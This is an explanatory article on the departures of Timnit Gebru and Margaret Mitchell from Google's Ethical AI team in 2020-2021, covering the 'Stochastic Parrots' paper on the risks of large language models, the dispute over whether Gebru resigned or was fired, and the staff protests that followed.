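# How Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell left Google in 2020–2021: their public accounts, Google's account and the dispute that followed

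## The two researchers, their team and the disputed paper

Timnit Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, lost her job on 2 December 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. These are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict words and can then write. Eleven weeks later Google fired Mitchell, who had founded the team. People still argue over the affair because Google says Gebru resigned and she says Google fired her, and because it raised the question of how far a company will let its own staff study the harms of what it sells.

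### Gebru and Mitchell

Gebru grew up in Addis Ababa in an Eritrean family and left at 15, after war broke out between Ethiopia and Eritrea. Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that she received refugee status in the United States, studied electrical engineering at Stanford, worked on audio circuits at Apple and then completed a doctorate in computer vision. For her thesis she identified 22 million cars in Google Street View images and used them to estimate the income, race and voting habits of neighbourhoods. By the time she finished, she had begun to distrust this kind of work, including her own, because data such as crime records might reflect the prejudices of the people who collected them.

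She made her name with *Gender Shades*, a study of that problem. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Her main project at Microsoft, where she worked from 2017, drew on her years in electronics, where every capacitor comes with a sheet giving its test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a similar sheet for every dataset, covering why it was made, what it contains, how it was collected and what it is fit for. She had also co-founded Black in AI, a nonprofit that supports Black researchers. At the field's main conference in 2016, she had counted six Black people among 8,500 attendees.

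Mitchell specialized in software that generates language from images. At Microsoft she worked on an app that describes the world aloud to blind people, and she noticed that one of her systems would call a pale-skinned figure a "person" and a dark-skinned one a "Black person". She moved to Google in 2016 to work on such faults full time. The following year two colleagues asked her to manage them, and the Ethical AI team grew out of that, according to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*. Several women with experience of Google warned Gebru against joining, but Mitchell persuaded her by offering to share the leadership, and Gebru started in September 2018.

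*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), their best-known joint work, applied the datasheet idea to finished systems. It proposed a record of one or two pages for each released model, stating its intended uses and its accuracy for different groups of people, and for combinations of groups such as older women with dark skin. The figures are given separately because an overall score can hide the kind of gap that *Gender Shades* had exposed.

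### The team and its managers

Both women reported to Samy Bengio, a veteran of Google's AI laboratory, Google Brain, who managed hundreds of people. Megan Kacholia, vice president of engineering at Google Research, ranked above Bengio, and Jeff Dean, the senior vice president who ran Google Research and its more than 3,000 employees, ranked above her. In late 2018 Dean was still Gebru's "boss's boss", in Simonite's words, but by the end of 2020 Gebru called Kacholia "your manager's manager" in an email that Platformer published in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*.

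The team numbered about a dozen. Its main job was research, and it had more freedom than Google's other "responsible AI" groups, which had closer ties to the business. Mitchell also wanted to change products. Her team got Gmail's Smart Reply feature changed so that it no longer defaulted to "he" for an engineer. Google's cloud division adopted model cards. The team also helped Google restrict its face-recognition service to identifying public figures for vetted media customers, while Microsoft and Amazon sold theirs for almost any purpose, including police work. Gebru and Mitchell got permission to hire social scientists as well as computer scientists. Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that they read 300 applications by hand, so that recruiters would not screen out certain groups, and hired two people.

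### Conflicts before the paper

Friction with management began early. Google had delayed its first paper on fairness in machine learning for months while managers debated whether to publish on the subject at all, and Mitchell attended rounds of meetings with lawyers about a study of smile detection. She also told Bloomberg that a human-resources representative, passing on colleagues' complaints, had called her unlikable, aggressive and self-promotional. Google said it found no evidence that anyone in the department used those words.

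In November 2018, two months into the job, Gebru joined the walkout in which thousands of employees protested at Google's handling of sexual harassment. She then wrote about "toxic men" and the shortage of senior women on Brain Women and Allies, an internal mailing list, and Dean and a human-resources representative called her in to discuss it. Soon afterwards she and Mitchell took a longer list of complaints to Dean over lunch. They said that women were in lower grades than less qualified men, that managers undermined women, and that Mitchell's promotion had stalled. People familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that Dean doubted that women were systematically graded too low or that Mitchell's treatment had to do with her sex, but promised to follow up. He later let Mitchell change supervisors, and Gebru got a promotion. In 2019 Gebru, Mitchell and two others circulated a document alleging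 that Google's research teams treated women as "punching bags".

The most serious dispute concerned a male researcher in Dean's organisation. In autumn 2018 Gebru and a colleague, Katherine Heller, reported that people at another institution had accused him of sexual harassment. About a month later, according to several people who spoke to Bloomberg, Dean put him in charge of a major new research initiative; in July 2019 Dean dismissed him for "leadership issues". The man then threatened legal action, and his lawyers accused the two women of defaming him. Google's lawyers advised them to hire their own counsel. Simonite reports that the women's lawyers warned Google of its duty to represent its employees, after which they heard little more. Gebru went further in her email of December 2020, writing that the company backed off only after her lawyers "threatened to sue Google". Google says it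 opened an investigation as soon as it received reports about the man, and that many of the accounts given to Bloomberg are inaccurate.

A Google researcher told Simonite anonymously that Gebru's behaviour was "very far outside the norm", and gave an example from the summer of 2020. A man had posted an enthusiastic note about a new text generator to a mailing list on AI papers. Gebru replied with a warning that such systems could produce racist and sexist language. When others carried on the conversation without acknowledging her, she publicly accused them of a common and toxic pattern of ignoring her, and a heated argument about racism and sexism followed. The researcher thought such episodes made people avoid her, or avoid certain technical subjects for fear of where the discussion would go. Gebru agrees that the exchange became heated but thinks it did some good. Some of her superiors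 also had reservations. Gebru says Bengio had to pass on the question of whether she understood that as a manager she would represent Google and could be fired.

Dean had recruited Gebru in person, given money to Black in AI and supported her promotion in spring 2020. But that same spring, the team faced months of questions from lawyers and from Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, about its plan to use a Waymo dataset to test whether cars detect pedestrians of some skin tones better than others. Gebru told Bloomberg that when persuasion inside the company failed, "sometimes our strategy was to get papers out externally", in the hope that outside attention would lead to change within Google.

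### Language models and Google Search

Developers train a language model by taking a large body of text, hiding a word or cutting the text short, and having the model predict what is missing. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions, to improve later ones. Nobody has to label the text, so developers can use almost any text on the web. They can then adapt the model to a particular task, such as answering questions, with far fewer examples than they would otherwise need.

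The two most discussed language models in 2020 were BERT, which Google released in 2018, and GPT-3, which the AI company OpenAI announced in June 2020. BERT predicts a missing word from the words on both sides of it and was used mainly to analyse text. GPT-3 continues a passage and could produce fluent articles, verse and computer code. BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words and GPT-3 on almost half a trillion.

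Google was already using this technology commercially. *Understanding searches better than ever before*, its October 2019 announcement, gives the example of a Brazilian asking whether a traveller "to usa" needs a visa. The old system overlooked the "to" and returned pages for Americans going to Brazil, but with BERT the search engine got the direction right. Google expected BERT to help with one in ten English-language searches in the United States. A year later, it was using BERT for almost every English query. When a reporter asked in 2019 whether the advertising team also used BERT, a search executive replied, "I'm sure they must be applying it."

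In September 2020 Gebru and Mitchell learned that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of large language models, without anyone from the Ethical AI team. That month Gebru asked Emily Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything on the ethics of such models. Bender had not, and they decided to write something together. Bender brought in a graduate student, Angelina McMillan-Major, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three others from her team. Dean had pointed Gebru towards the subject himself, suggesting in a performance review that she help the people building language models to keep to Google's AI principles. (Bloomberg places this in the spring of 2020, Simonite in October.)

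### The argument of "Stochastic Parrots"

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) ask whether language models can be too big. They surveyed existing research and argued from it rather than running new experiments. Bender told reporters that the aim was to take stock of the field, and Mitchell expected readers to find the result boring. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* counted 128 references in the draft at the centre of the dispute. The published version, which the authors revised in January 2021, has 158, so it differs somewhat from the draft that Google's reviewers saw.

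The authors begin with growth. They list twelve models with their sizes, six of which appear here.

| Year | Model | Developer | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | BERT | Google | 340 million | 16 GB |
| 2019 | MegatronLM | NVIDIA | 8.3 billion | 174 GB |
| 2020 | T-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion | 174 GB |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 570 GB |
| 2020 | GShard | Google | 600 billion | not given |
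| 2021 | Switch-C | Google | 1.57 trillion | 745 GB |

From the first row to the last the number of parameters rises about 4,600-fold and the amount of text about 47-fold.

The first concern is the energy and money needed to train large language models. The figures come from a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and colleagues, who estimated that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, when an average person accounts for about 5 tonnes a year. That procedure included an automated search through many possible designs for the network. A single training run of BERT's basic version needed roughly the energy of a flight across the United States. Strubell's group also estimated that raising a standard score for English-to-German translation by just 0.1 points cost about $150,000 in computing. Bender and colleagues ask whether it is fair that people in the Maldives, which rising seas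 may cover by 2100, should suffer the environmental harm from ever larger English models when nobody builds comparable ones for Dhivehi, the language spoken there. They want researchers to report energy use and to count efficiency as part of a model's performance.

The second argument is that training text drawn from much of the web still does not represent everyone. Some people have little internet access, and others leave sites where they are harassed. OpenAI chose the text for GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, by following links from the discussion site Reddit. A 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Filtering can make the text even less representative. The developers of one widely used collection removed every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them sexual, which excludes pornography but also much of what gay and transgender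 people write for one another. Text also becomes dated, so a model keeps repeating the vocabulary of its training text after a movement such as Black Lives Matter has changed how people speak.

Testing the finished model is only a partial remedy, because a tester has to know in advance which groups to check, and the automatic tools that score text for abuse are also biased. Some rate a sentence as more toxic merely because it mentions a marginalised group. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" uses the term "documentation debt" for the situation in which a dataset is undocumented and too large to document afterwards. It recommends setting a budget for documentation at the start and collecting only as much text as that budget covers, which extends Gebru's datasheet proposal into a limit on dataset size.

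Bender and colleagues' third argument is that work on ever larger models wastes effort by taking time from methods that need less data and could serve more languages. About a quarter of the papers they sampled from three leading language-technology conferences since 2018 cited BERT, and many researchers were using such models to beat tests of language understanding. Bender and colleagues hold that the models pass these tests without understanding anything. They cite experiments in which other researchers altered test questions to remove accidental clues and the apparent understanding disappeared. They also draw on earlier work by Bender and Alexander Koller, which argued that language pairs form with meaning and that a model trained on text alone receives only the form. The experiments concern particular models and tests, but the theoretical argument, if it is right, applies to any system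 trained only on text, however large.

The paper's title comes from its fourth argument. When people read a fluent passage, they automatically imagine someone behind it who means something. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that a language model means nothing by its text. It strings together word sequences according to how likely they are, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance). Readers may absorb stereotypes from such text, which then goes back onto the web, where developers collect it to train the next model. Extremists could fill a message board with invented sympathisers to draw in recruits, a use for which two other researchers had already tried out GPT-3. Fluency can also hide mistakes. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them"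 in Hebrew. Separately, users can extract personal details that a model has memorised, and larger models are more prone to this than smaller ones.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" mainly recommends planning. Before building anything, it says, developers should weigh the environmental and financial costs, consult the people the system might harm, and hold a "pre-mortem", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. The paper also considers the objection that moving away from larger models might hurt some of the people it aims to protect, because those models had improved speech recognition and, with it, automatic captions for deaf people. It answers that there may be other ways to improve captions, and that if large models do prove necessary, developers could watermark the text they generate so that others can detect it. The paper does not call for an end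 to research on large models, but asks researchers to weigh the risks against the benefits and put more of their effort elsewhere. Its sharpest warning is about systems designed to pass as human, which it says carry a risk of "extreme harms".

The published paper lists four authors: Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and "Shmargaret Shmitchell", affiliated with "The Aether". Google had told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take its employees' names off it, and the fourth name is a thinly disguised version of Mitchell's. The affiliation also looks like a private joke, since Gebru had titled her reply to Google's unnamed reviewers "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google". According to a note at the end, seven people wrote the paper, and their employer required some of them to remove their names. Samy Bengio is among the colleagues thanked for their comments.

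## Gebru's removal and the two accounts of it

### From approval to the order to withdraw

Google researchers needed the company's approval before sending a paper to an outside journal or conference. Gebru submitted "Stochastic Parrots" for review on 7 October 2020 and received approval a day later, according to Vice. Gebru and her co-authors sent it to FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency that she had helped to found.

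Many people at Google knew about the paper. Gebru had told the public relations and policy staff about it before writing began, and she later wrote that in two months they did nothing but ask for updates. She also described the draft to Dean in her October response to his annual review of her work. He replied that it was "not my area of expertise" but that he would learn from reading it. Marian Croak, an executive on one of Google's internal review panels, asked for a copy. According to Gebru, the draft went to more than 30 researchers for comment. She told MIT Technology Review that they included developers of large models and people she expected to disagree with her.

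On Thursday 19 November, Gebru received a calendar invitation to a meeting about two and a half hours later. At the meeting, Megan Kacholia, the vice president two levels above her, told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. As Gebru recalled to Simonite, Kacholia said that product leaders and others in the company had judged the work unacceptable, but was vague about their reasons. Gebru wept. Google's communications staff had disputed the wording of her team's papers before, and she had expected another dispute of that kind.

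Kacholia then gave Samy Bengio, Gebru's manager, a document listing objections to the paper and told him to read it to Gebru without sending it to her, which he did on Thanksgiving Day. Outsiders know the document only from Gebru's memory and the notes she took as he read. Its criticisms were that the paper treated its subjects "casually" and painted too bleak a picture. According to the document, Google had engineered all its own uses of language models to avoid the problems described. It included no specific suggestions for changes. Gebru spent the holiday writing a six-page reply, in which she asked how the authors might revise the paper. She sent it to Kacholia on the Friday, hoping for "further conversation rather than just further orders". On Monday 30 November Kacholia wrote back asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the names.

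### The emails of 1 and 2 December

Gebru sent two emails on Tuesday 1 December. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise she would leave, after enough time to make sure her team could cope. Data Center Dynamics noted at the time that nobody had published this email, so outsiders have had to rely on descriptions of it.

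Gebru sent the second email to Brain Women and Allies, and Platformer printed it in full. Two colleagues had been writing a document about the research organisation's hiring, dismayed that only about 14% of that year's recruits were women. Gebru told them to stop writing such documents "because it doesn't make a difference". Bengio had hired 39% women, she wrote, but managers had no incentive to do the same and faced no consequences for failing. She recounted the order to withdraw the paper, called it "silencing marginalized voices", and urged her readers to concentrate on holding leaders accountable. She also urged them to think about outside pressure, such as that from the Congressional Black Caucus, which she believed had first forced technology companies to publish their diversity figures.

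Kacholia rejected the conditions by email on Wednesday 2 December. "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects," she wrote, because parts of the message to the mailing list showed "behavior inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru was on holiday in Austin, Texas, and Google had already cut off her work account. She learned the news when one of her staff messaged her, "You resigned??", and then found Kacholia's email in her personal inbox. Vice reported that Bengio had not known of any resignation either.

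That night Gebru announced on Twitter (now X) that Google had fired her. "I hadn't resigned," she wrote in a post that Information Age (2020) reproduced. She had asked for "simple conditions first" and said she would respond after her holiday. (The Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* attributes the dismissal email to Dean, but Gebru's posts mention her "manager's manager", which fits Kacholia.)

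Dean gave Google's version to his staff on Thursday morning. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper only a day before its deadline, when Google requires two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for the reviewers' comments. A group from several departments then found that it "didn't meet our bar for publication", and the authors received feedback explaining why. According to Dean, Gebru had demanded, among other things, the identity of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted, and had said she would leave if she did not get it. "We accept and respect her decision to resign from Google," he wrote.

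Dean also regretted that hundreds of employees had received an email from her telling them to "stop work on critical DEI programs" (diversity, equity and inclusion). That is broader than her actual request. She dismissed the company's diversity targets and its talk of mentoring as useless, but she told people to stop writing documents and wanted them to put the effort into changing how Google treats its leaders' failures. Dean's remark that the authors "were given feedback" also omits details reported by the employee group Google Walkout for Real Change, which said the authors received nothing in writing, could not discuss the objections with the people who had made them, and had no chance to revise.

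Dean soon put the email online with a longer note in which he defended Google's "strong track record of publishing work that challenges the status quo", as Axios' *Tech research becomes hazardous ground* (2020) reported. When he shared it on Twitter, he again called Gebru's departure a resignation, according to The Hill's *Google CEO says company will review disputed dismissal of top AI researcher*.

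### Resigned or fired

The two sides describe the email to Kacholia in much the same way. Dean wrote that Gebru would "leave Google and work on an end date" if the company refused her demands. Gebru told the Los Angeles Times that without more discussion she would plan to resign after a transition period, and she wrote on Twitter that she had asked to negotiate a last date after her holiday. VentureBeat reported her as saying she never offered to resign, which is hard to reconcile with her Los Angeles Times interview. Kacholia evidently also read the email as proposing a later departure, since she wrote that it should happen faster. So Gebru made a conditional offer to leave at a date still to be agreed. Google rejected the conditions, chose the date itself, and gave her conduct as the reason for making it earlier.

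Vice reported that California law counts a worker as fired if she announces that she will resign on a certain date and her employer dismisses her at once. Gebru had not named a date, and the rule also depends on pay. It comes from the state's unemployment insurance scheme, where officials must decide which side ended the job. The California Employment Development Department's guide for those officials, *Voluntary Quit VQ 135*, bases the decision on whether the employer pays the worker for the rest of her notice period. In one of its cases, a woman gave notice on 24 October that she would leave on 15 November. Her employer let her work only until 31 October and paid her nothing for the remaining time, so the appeals board held that she had been discharged. In another, the employer sent a worker home on 26 December but paid her to the end of the month, when her notice ran out, and the board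 held that she had quit. Under this test, Gebru's case depends on whether Google kept paying her after 2 December, and for how long. Neither Dean's email nor her posts make that clear.

Google could also argue under the same scheme that Gebru had in effect quit. California treats a dismissed worker as having quit if she did something that left her employer "no reasonable alternative", and she knew or should have known that it would cost her the job. An ultimatum might qualify. In the nearest precedent, a marketing director named Stephanie Kelley was returning from stress leave after complaining of sexual harassment. Her lawyer asked for a written job description and a decision on her holiday dates, among other things. The company called these unacceptable conditions and ended her employment. Rubin (2014), writing for the appeal court in *Kelley v. California Unemployment Insurance Appeals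 Board*, held that the company had fired her. Her lawyer had made requests but never said she would stay away if the company refused them. Even if the lawyer was bluffing, the company had to refuse the requests and see whether Kelley returned before it could treat her as having quit.

Gebru's position is weaker than Kelley's in one respect, since she did say she would leave. But Google didn't have to end her job that day. It could have refused her conditions and agreed a leaving date, as she had proposed, or asked whether she still meant to go. "Fired" therefore better describes what happened on 2 December, though Google can fairly say that she raised the prospect of leaving first. No court or agency is known to have ruled on whether she resigned or was fired, and a ruling on unemployment benefits would not decide whether Google had treated her unlawfully.

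### The two-week rule

Dean's complaint about short notice matches the dates, because the authors submitted the paper for review a day before Google approved it. The Ethical AI team replied with figures on how Google applied the rule. Most approvals came just before the outside deadline, and 41% came after it. The Verge (2020) reviewed the internal analysis behind these figures.

If two papers in five got approval after their deadlines had passed, Google was not really enforcing a two-week requirement. The team went further and said that the company applied its policy "unevenly and discriminatorily". The figures cannot show that without a record of whose late papers Google approved and whose it stopped, and of how many late papers dealt with subjects as sensitive as the technology behind its search engine. Nicolas Le Roux, a researcher in Google's Montreal office, made the team's point in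 general terms on Twitter, writing that the easiest way to discriminate is to make strict rules and then choose when to enforce them.

The late submission also does little to explain what followed. Six weeks passed between the approval and the meeting with Kacholia, three times the period Dean said reviewers needed. Gebru wrote that the 27 November deadline was unrelated to the conference's timetable. A late submission might justify a review afterwards, but it gave Google no reason to keep the authors from seeing or answering the reviewers' comments.

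### The quality of the paper

Dean wrote in his email to staff that the paper had ignored relevant research. He said, for example, that it discussed the environmental impact of large models but left out later work that made them much more efficient, and that it raised the problem of bias but left out recent methods of reducing it. In his public note he added that describing risks without pointing to ways of mitigating them "misses the mark".

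MIT Technology Review, which obtained the draft from Emily Bender, found that it mentioned several attempts to make models smaller and more efficient, and others to measure their bias, but argued that these were not enough. Dean was therefore wrong to suggest that the authors had overlooked efficiency altogether, though they may have missed particular papers. His second example may have been stronger, because measuring bias is not the same as reducing it. The published text cannot settle this, because the authors revised it in January 2021, weeks after learning of Dean's objections.

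Researchers inside and outside Google found the remedy odder than the criticism. Authors normally deal with missing references by adding them, and Bender said she was "very open" to suggestions. Le Roux wrote that Google had always checked his own submissions for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review". Dean said that the company aimed to match the rigour of peer-reviewed journals. FAccT's reviewers then accepted the paper, which shows that specialists thought it fit to publish, though not that Dean's examples were wrong. Simonite reports that Dean repeated his complaint about the environmental section so often that colleagues joked about carving "I have an objection to Parrots section three" on his tombstone.

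Some people with no part in the dispute also criticized the paper, including Yoav Goldberg, who works on language technology. In *A criticism of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots"* (2021), Goldberg wrote that he agreed with most of the paper and that the final version was "much improved" on a draft he had read months earlier. But he thought it was wrong to focus on model size, because most of the harms it describes do not depend on size. He also thought it took political positions, for instance on whether a model should reflect language as people use it or as they ought to use it, without saying that they were political or giving the other side. These objections concern the paper's argument, unlike Dean's, which concerned missing literature.

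The longest-running technical dispute is over the paper's estimate of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which it took from Emma Strubell and colleagues. In April 2021, *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, by David Patterson, Dean and others, put the true figure at about one eighty-eighth of that, or some 3 tonnes. Strubell's group had assumed that the automated search for a model design tested full-size models on ordinary hardware. Google had tested much smaller models, on more efficient chips and in more efficient data centres. Developers also run such a search only once and can then reuse the design it finds, so the figure never represented the emissions from an ordinary training run. In 2022 the group published a second paper, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*.

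Strubell conceded in a later Twitter thread that Dean's figures were "technically more correct", but said this was mainly because he had access to private company data, and that the original estimate had been reasonable given the information available in 2019, when Strubell was still a graduate student. Strubell called the forecast in the 2022 title unsupported and objected to Dean repeatedly returning to an old estimate. In Strubell's view, this used his seniority against a junior researcher and drew attention away from newer and larger models. Strubell also cited a figure from Google's own paper showing that machine learning accounted for 10 to 15% of the company's energy use from 2019 to 2021.

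Patterson and Dean were right about the number, so the paper's most striking example was wrong. But their correction appeared four months after Gebru left, so she and her co-authors could not have cited it, and Dean did not mention any error in the number in his email of 3 December. The correction also does not affect the paper's figure for a single training run of BERT.

### Possible motives

Gebru has blamed a combination of censorship, racism and sexism. The document that Bengio read to her supports the charge of censorship, if her notes are accurate, because its complaints about a bleak picture and its defence of Google's own systems sound more like a company protecting a product than a scientific review. Google's search engine, which already used language models, brought in $26.3 billion in the most recent quarter, according to Vice. One employee with experience of the review process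 told Simonite that resistance grew "the closer the research started getting to search and ads". However, Dean had encouraged Gebru to work on the subject, and Google had approved dozens of papers by her and her colleagues. Other researchers told Simonite that managers often had worries about AI papers but that authors could usually work through them, so commercial sensitivity may explain why Google objected to this paper but not why it refused to negotiate.

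Most of the evidence that racism and sexism played a part concerns the context of Gebru's removal. Gebru said she was the first Black woman to work as a research scientist at Google, and she contrasted her treatment with that of men who had left the company after gross misconduct with "$80 million" and "a nice little exit". Leslie Miley, a former Google employee, told Allyn (2020) that he did not believe the company would have treated a white man the same way. Reuters' *California probes Google's treatment of Black female workers* (2021) reported that the state's civil rights regulator had repeatedly interviewed several Black women about their time there. In May 2025 Google agreed to settle a class action by Black employees but strongly disagreed that it had treated anyone improperly; Newsday mentions Gebru as an earlier critic, not as a party. This evidence makes her explanation plausible.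 Direct evidence would be a comparable case in which Google handled a white or male author's paper differently, or a record of what the managers said to one another, but neither has come to light.

Google's own explanation is Gebru's conduct, some of which is documented in an email. On 1 December she told colleagues on a company mailing list that Google's diversity work was pointless and that they should consider outside pressure. Many employers would object to that from a manager. The email can explain why Google ended her employment so quickly, the next day, but not why it had ordered the paper withdrawn twelve days before she sent it. Google also told Simonite that managers had held back details of the feedback partly because they feared she would spread it around the company, so they seem to have distrusted her before she wrote to the list.

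Some colleagues suspected a rivalry between teams. Two of the "responsible AI" groups with closer ties to Google's products had attended the September meeting on language models, but Gebru's team had not. The colleagues suspected that these groups saw her and her co-authors as intruding on their work. This would fit Kacholia's reference to product leaders, but the colleagues were guessing, and Simonite does not name them.

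More than one of these motives could easily have been involved, and different managers may have had different ones. Simonite could not establish who decided to stop the paper or why. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that she had suspicions about which vice presidents were behind it, but could not imagine Dean starting it and was surprised that he had signed off on her removal. When asked whether the paper was the real cause, she said she didn't know.

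## The staff protests, Mitchell's firing and what Google changed

### The petition and the team's demands

Late on Thursday 3 December, the day after Gebru lost her job, her colleagues in Google Walkout for Real Change published an open letter on Medium. In a passage TechTarget quoted, they wrote that she had faced "defensiveness, racism, gaslighting, research censorship, and now a retaliatory firing". They called on Dean and the others who had rejected the paper to meet the Ethical AI team and explain how they had reached their decision. They also asked Google to tell the public what had happened and to make an "unequivocal commitment to research integrity and academic freedom".

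By mid-morning on Friday in California more than 1,400 people had signed, nearly 600 of them Google employees, as Kahn reported in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* (2020). On Monday 7 December The Jakarta Post (2020) put the total at nearly 3,300, with slightly more than 1,400 from Google. MIT Technology Review gave figures for 15 December of over 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people, so the number of employees had more than quadrupled in eleven days. It then levelled off. Kahn (2021), in *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher*, put it at 2,700 in January. (His total of close to 6,000 is lower than the December figures add up to, so it was probably out of date.)

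Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, wrote to all staff on 9 December. According to The Hill, he said that Gebru's departure had led some employees to question their place at Google, and added, "I want to say how sorry I am for that". He promised a review that would consider everything from "de-escalation strategies" to new procedures. He apologized for the effect on other people but did not concede that Google had treated Gebru wrongly. In comments quoted by CJR, Gebru said Google was sorry for how the affair had played out but not yet for what it had done to her. She told VentureBeat that the talk of de-escalation was "dehumanizing" and portrayed her as an angry Black woman.

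A week later, on 16 December, Alex Hanna, a researcher who had worked under Gebru, sent Pichai and other executives the Ethical AI team's own demands, which were more specific than the petition's. Eidelson and Bergen (2020), in *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher*, reported that the team wanted Megan Kacholia out of its chain of management because "we have lost trust in her as a leader". The team asked Google to invite Gebru back at a higher level, and asked Dean and Kacholia to apologise to her. It also wanted racial literacy training for managers and a public commitment to academic integrity. The researchers argued that they had to be able to challenge Google's short-term interests and revenue plans in their work.

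Employees had some reason to doubt that a list of demands would achieve much. After the 2018 walkout Google stopped forcing staff to take workplace claims to private arbitration, but it left most of the organisers' other demands unmet, including one for an employee representative on the board. In January 2021 about 200 workers announced that they had formed the Alphabet Workers Union, citing the treatment of Gebru as one reason, and Mitchell joined it.

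### Mitchell's essay

Mitchell, who was still leading the team, wrote an essay giving her view of the firing between Gebru's removal on 2 December and the middle of January. VentureBeat reported that she emailed it to Google shortly before the company put her under investigation on 19 January. She made it public in early February by attaching a copy to a tweet, according to The Vibes' *Google fires another lead AI ethics researcher* (2021).

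Mitchell's main claim in the essay is that bad technology and the decision to fire Gebru both resulted from a lack of foresight. She writes that AI researchers usually choose their questions by trying to do something novel or to improve a system's performance on a given task. She instead imagined the society she wanted and worked backwards to what she should study now. That led her team to subjects such as how to report a system's performance and how to stop runaway feedback loops. She holds that such foresight needs people with different experiences. She doesn't explain why, joking that her team has already done so in several presentations, but her reasoning is presumably that people with similar lives will overlook the same harms. She adds that people with different experiences can contribute properly only if they belong and their employer treats them as belonging.

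She then argues that people in different jobs at Google have different incentives, and that those of senior people count for more. A few executives with similar backgrounds, thinking about the short term, can therefore push through a decision that looks foolish to almost everyone else. She says this is how Google came to fire Gebru and call it a resignation. She also suggests that the firing grew out of the same racism and sexism that AI systems tend to absorb.

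Google had just promoted Gebru and Mitchell to staff research scientist, a grade Mitchell compares in the essay to a tenured professorship, and they had thought it gave them some job security. Mitchell objects that the reviewers of "Stochastic Parrots" knew who had written it, while the authors did not know who was reviewing it. She says this arrangement is known to allow bias against women. She points out that Gebru made her stand exactly 65 years after Rosa Parks refused to accept worse treatment than other bus passengers. She writes that Dean and Kacholia should take responsibility and that Gebru deserves an apology.

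Mitchell argues more convincingly that Google lacked foresight than that it acted out of prejudice. Google's managers plainly misjudged how people would react, since thousands signed a petition and the company's chief executive promised a review within a week. But managers can be short-sighted without being racist or sexist, and Mitchell writes only that Gebru's firing "seems" to have come from prejudice. She points out that Google publicly called Gebru's scholarship insufficient, and that none of Gebru's fellow researchers had to obey orders from anonymous reviewers. But she does not describe a comparable paper by another researcher, which would help to show that prejudice explains the difference. In January she went looking for records of discrimination.

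### The lockout

Sources inside Google told Simonite that Mitchell wrote a script to retrieve her notes on incidents of alleged discrimination from her company Gmail account. Axios' *Scoop* (2021) cites a source who said she was searching her own messages for examples of discriminatory treatment of Gebru. *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (Kahn, 2021) attributes much the same explanation to Mitchell herself.

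On Tuesday 19 January Gebru tweeted that Mitchell's work email seemed to have stopped working. Google confirmed to Axios that it had locked the account. It said that its security systems do this automatically when an account seems at risk of compromise or when someone triggers a rule about sensitive data. In this case, the company said, the account had "exfiltrated thousands of files" and passed them to several accounts outside Google. ("Exfiltrate" is security jargon for taking data out of a protected system.)

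Earlier that day Mitchell had mocked Pichai on Twitter for planning to meet the leaders of historically Black colleges. If Google had a problem with alienating Black women, she wrote, it could try to undo the damage or "try to find more Black people to like you". The union called the lockout retaliation in its *AWU statement on retaliation against Margaret Mitchell* (2021) and complained that Google, which usually refuses to discuss individual employees, had tried to tarnish her reputation with claims the company was still investigating.

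If the lock on Mitchell's account was automatic, as Google said, her tweet did not cause it. But before the investigation had established anything, somebody at Google decided to tell a reporter what the company suspected her of. The union's complaint about that seems fair.

### The firing

Mitchell remained locked out of her email and calendar for a month. On Friday 19 February she wrote on Twitter that she was "in too much pain to articulate much of anything useful", and that she believed Google was increasingly punishing her team for the trauma the team had suffered over Gebru. A minute later, according to Bloomberg's *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021), she added, "I'm fired." Zoubin Ghahramani, a research director, and a company lawyer told her team about the firing at a meeting they had called at short notice. They gave little explanation, according to a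 person familiar with the meeting cited in The Business Standard's *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows*.

In a public statement, Google said that a review had confirmed "multiple violations" of its code of conduct and security policies. It said these included the removal of "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees", as quoted in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader*. It added that investigators and a review committee had recommended disciplinary action. Mitchell's lawyers replied in a press release that Google had fired her after she raised "concerns of race and gender equity", Simonite reports. Hanna accused the company of running a "smear campaign" against both women.

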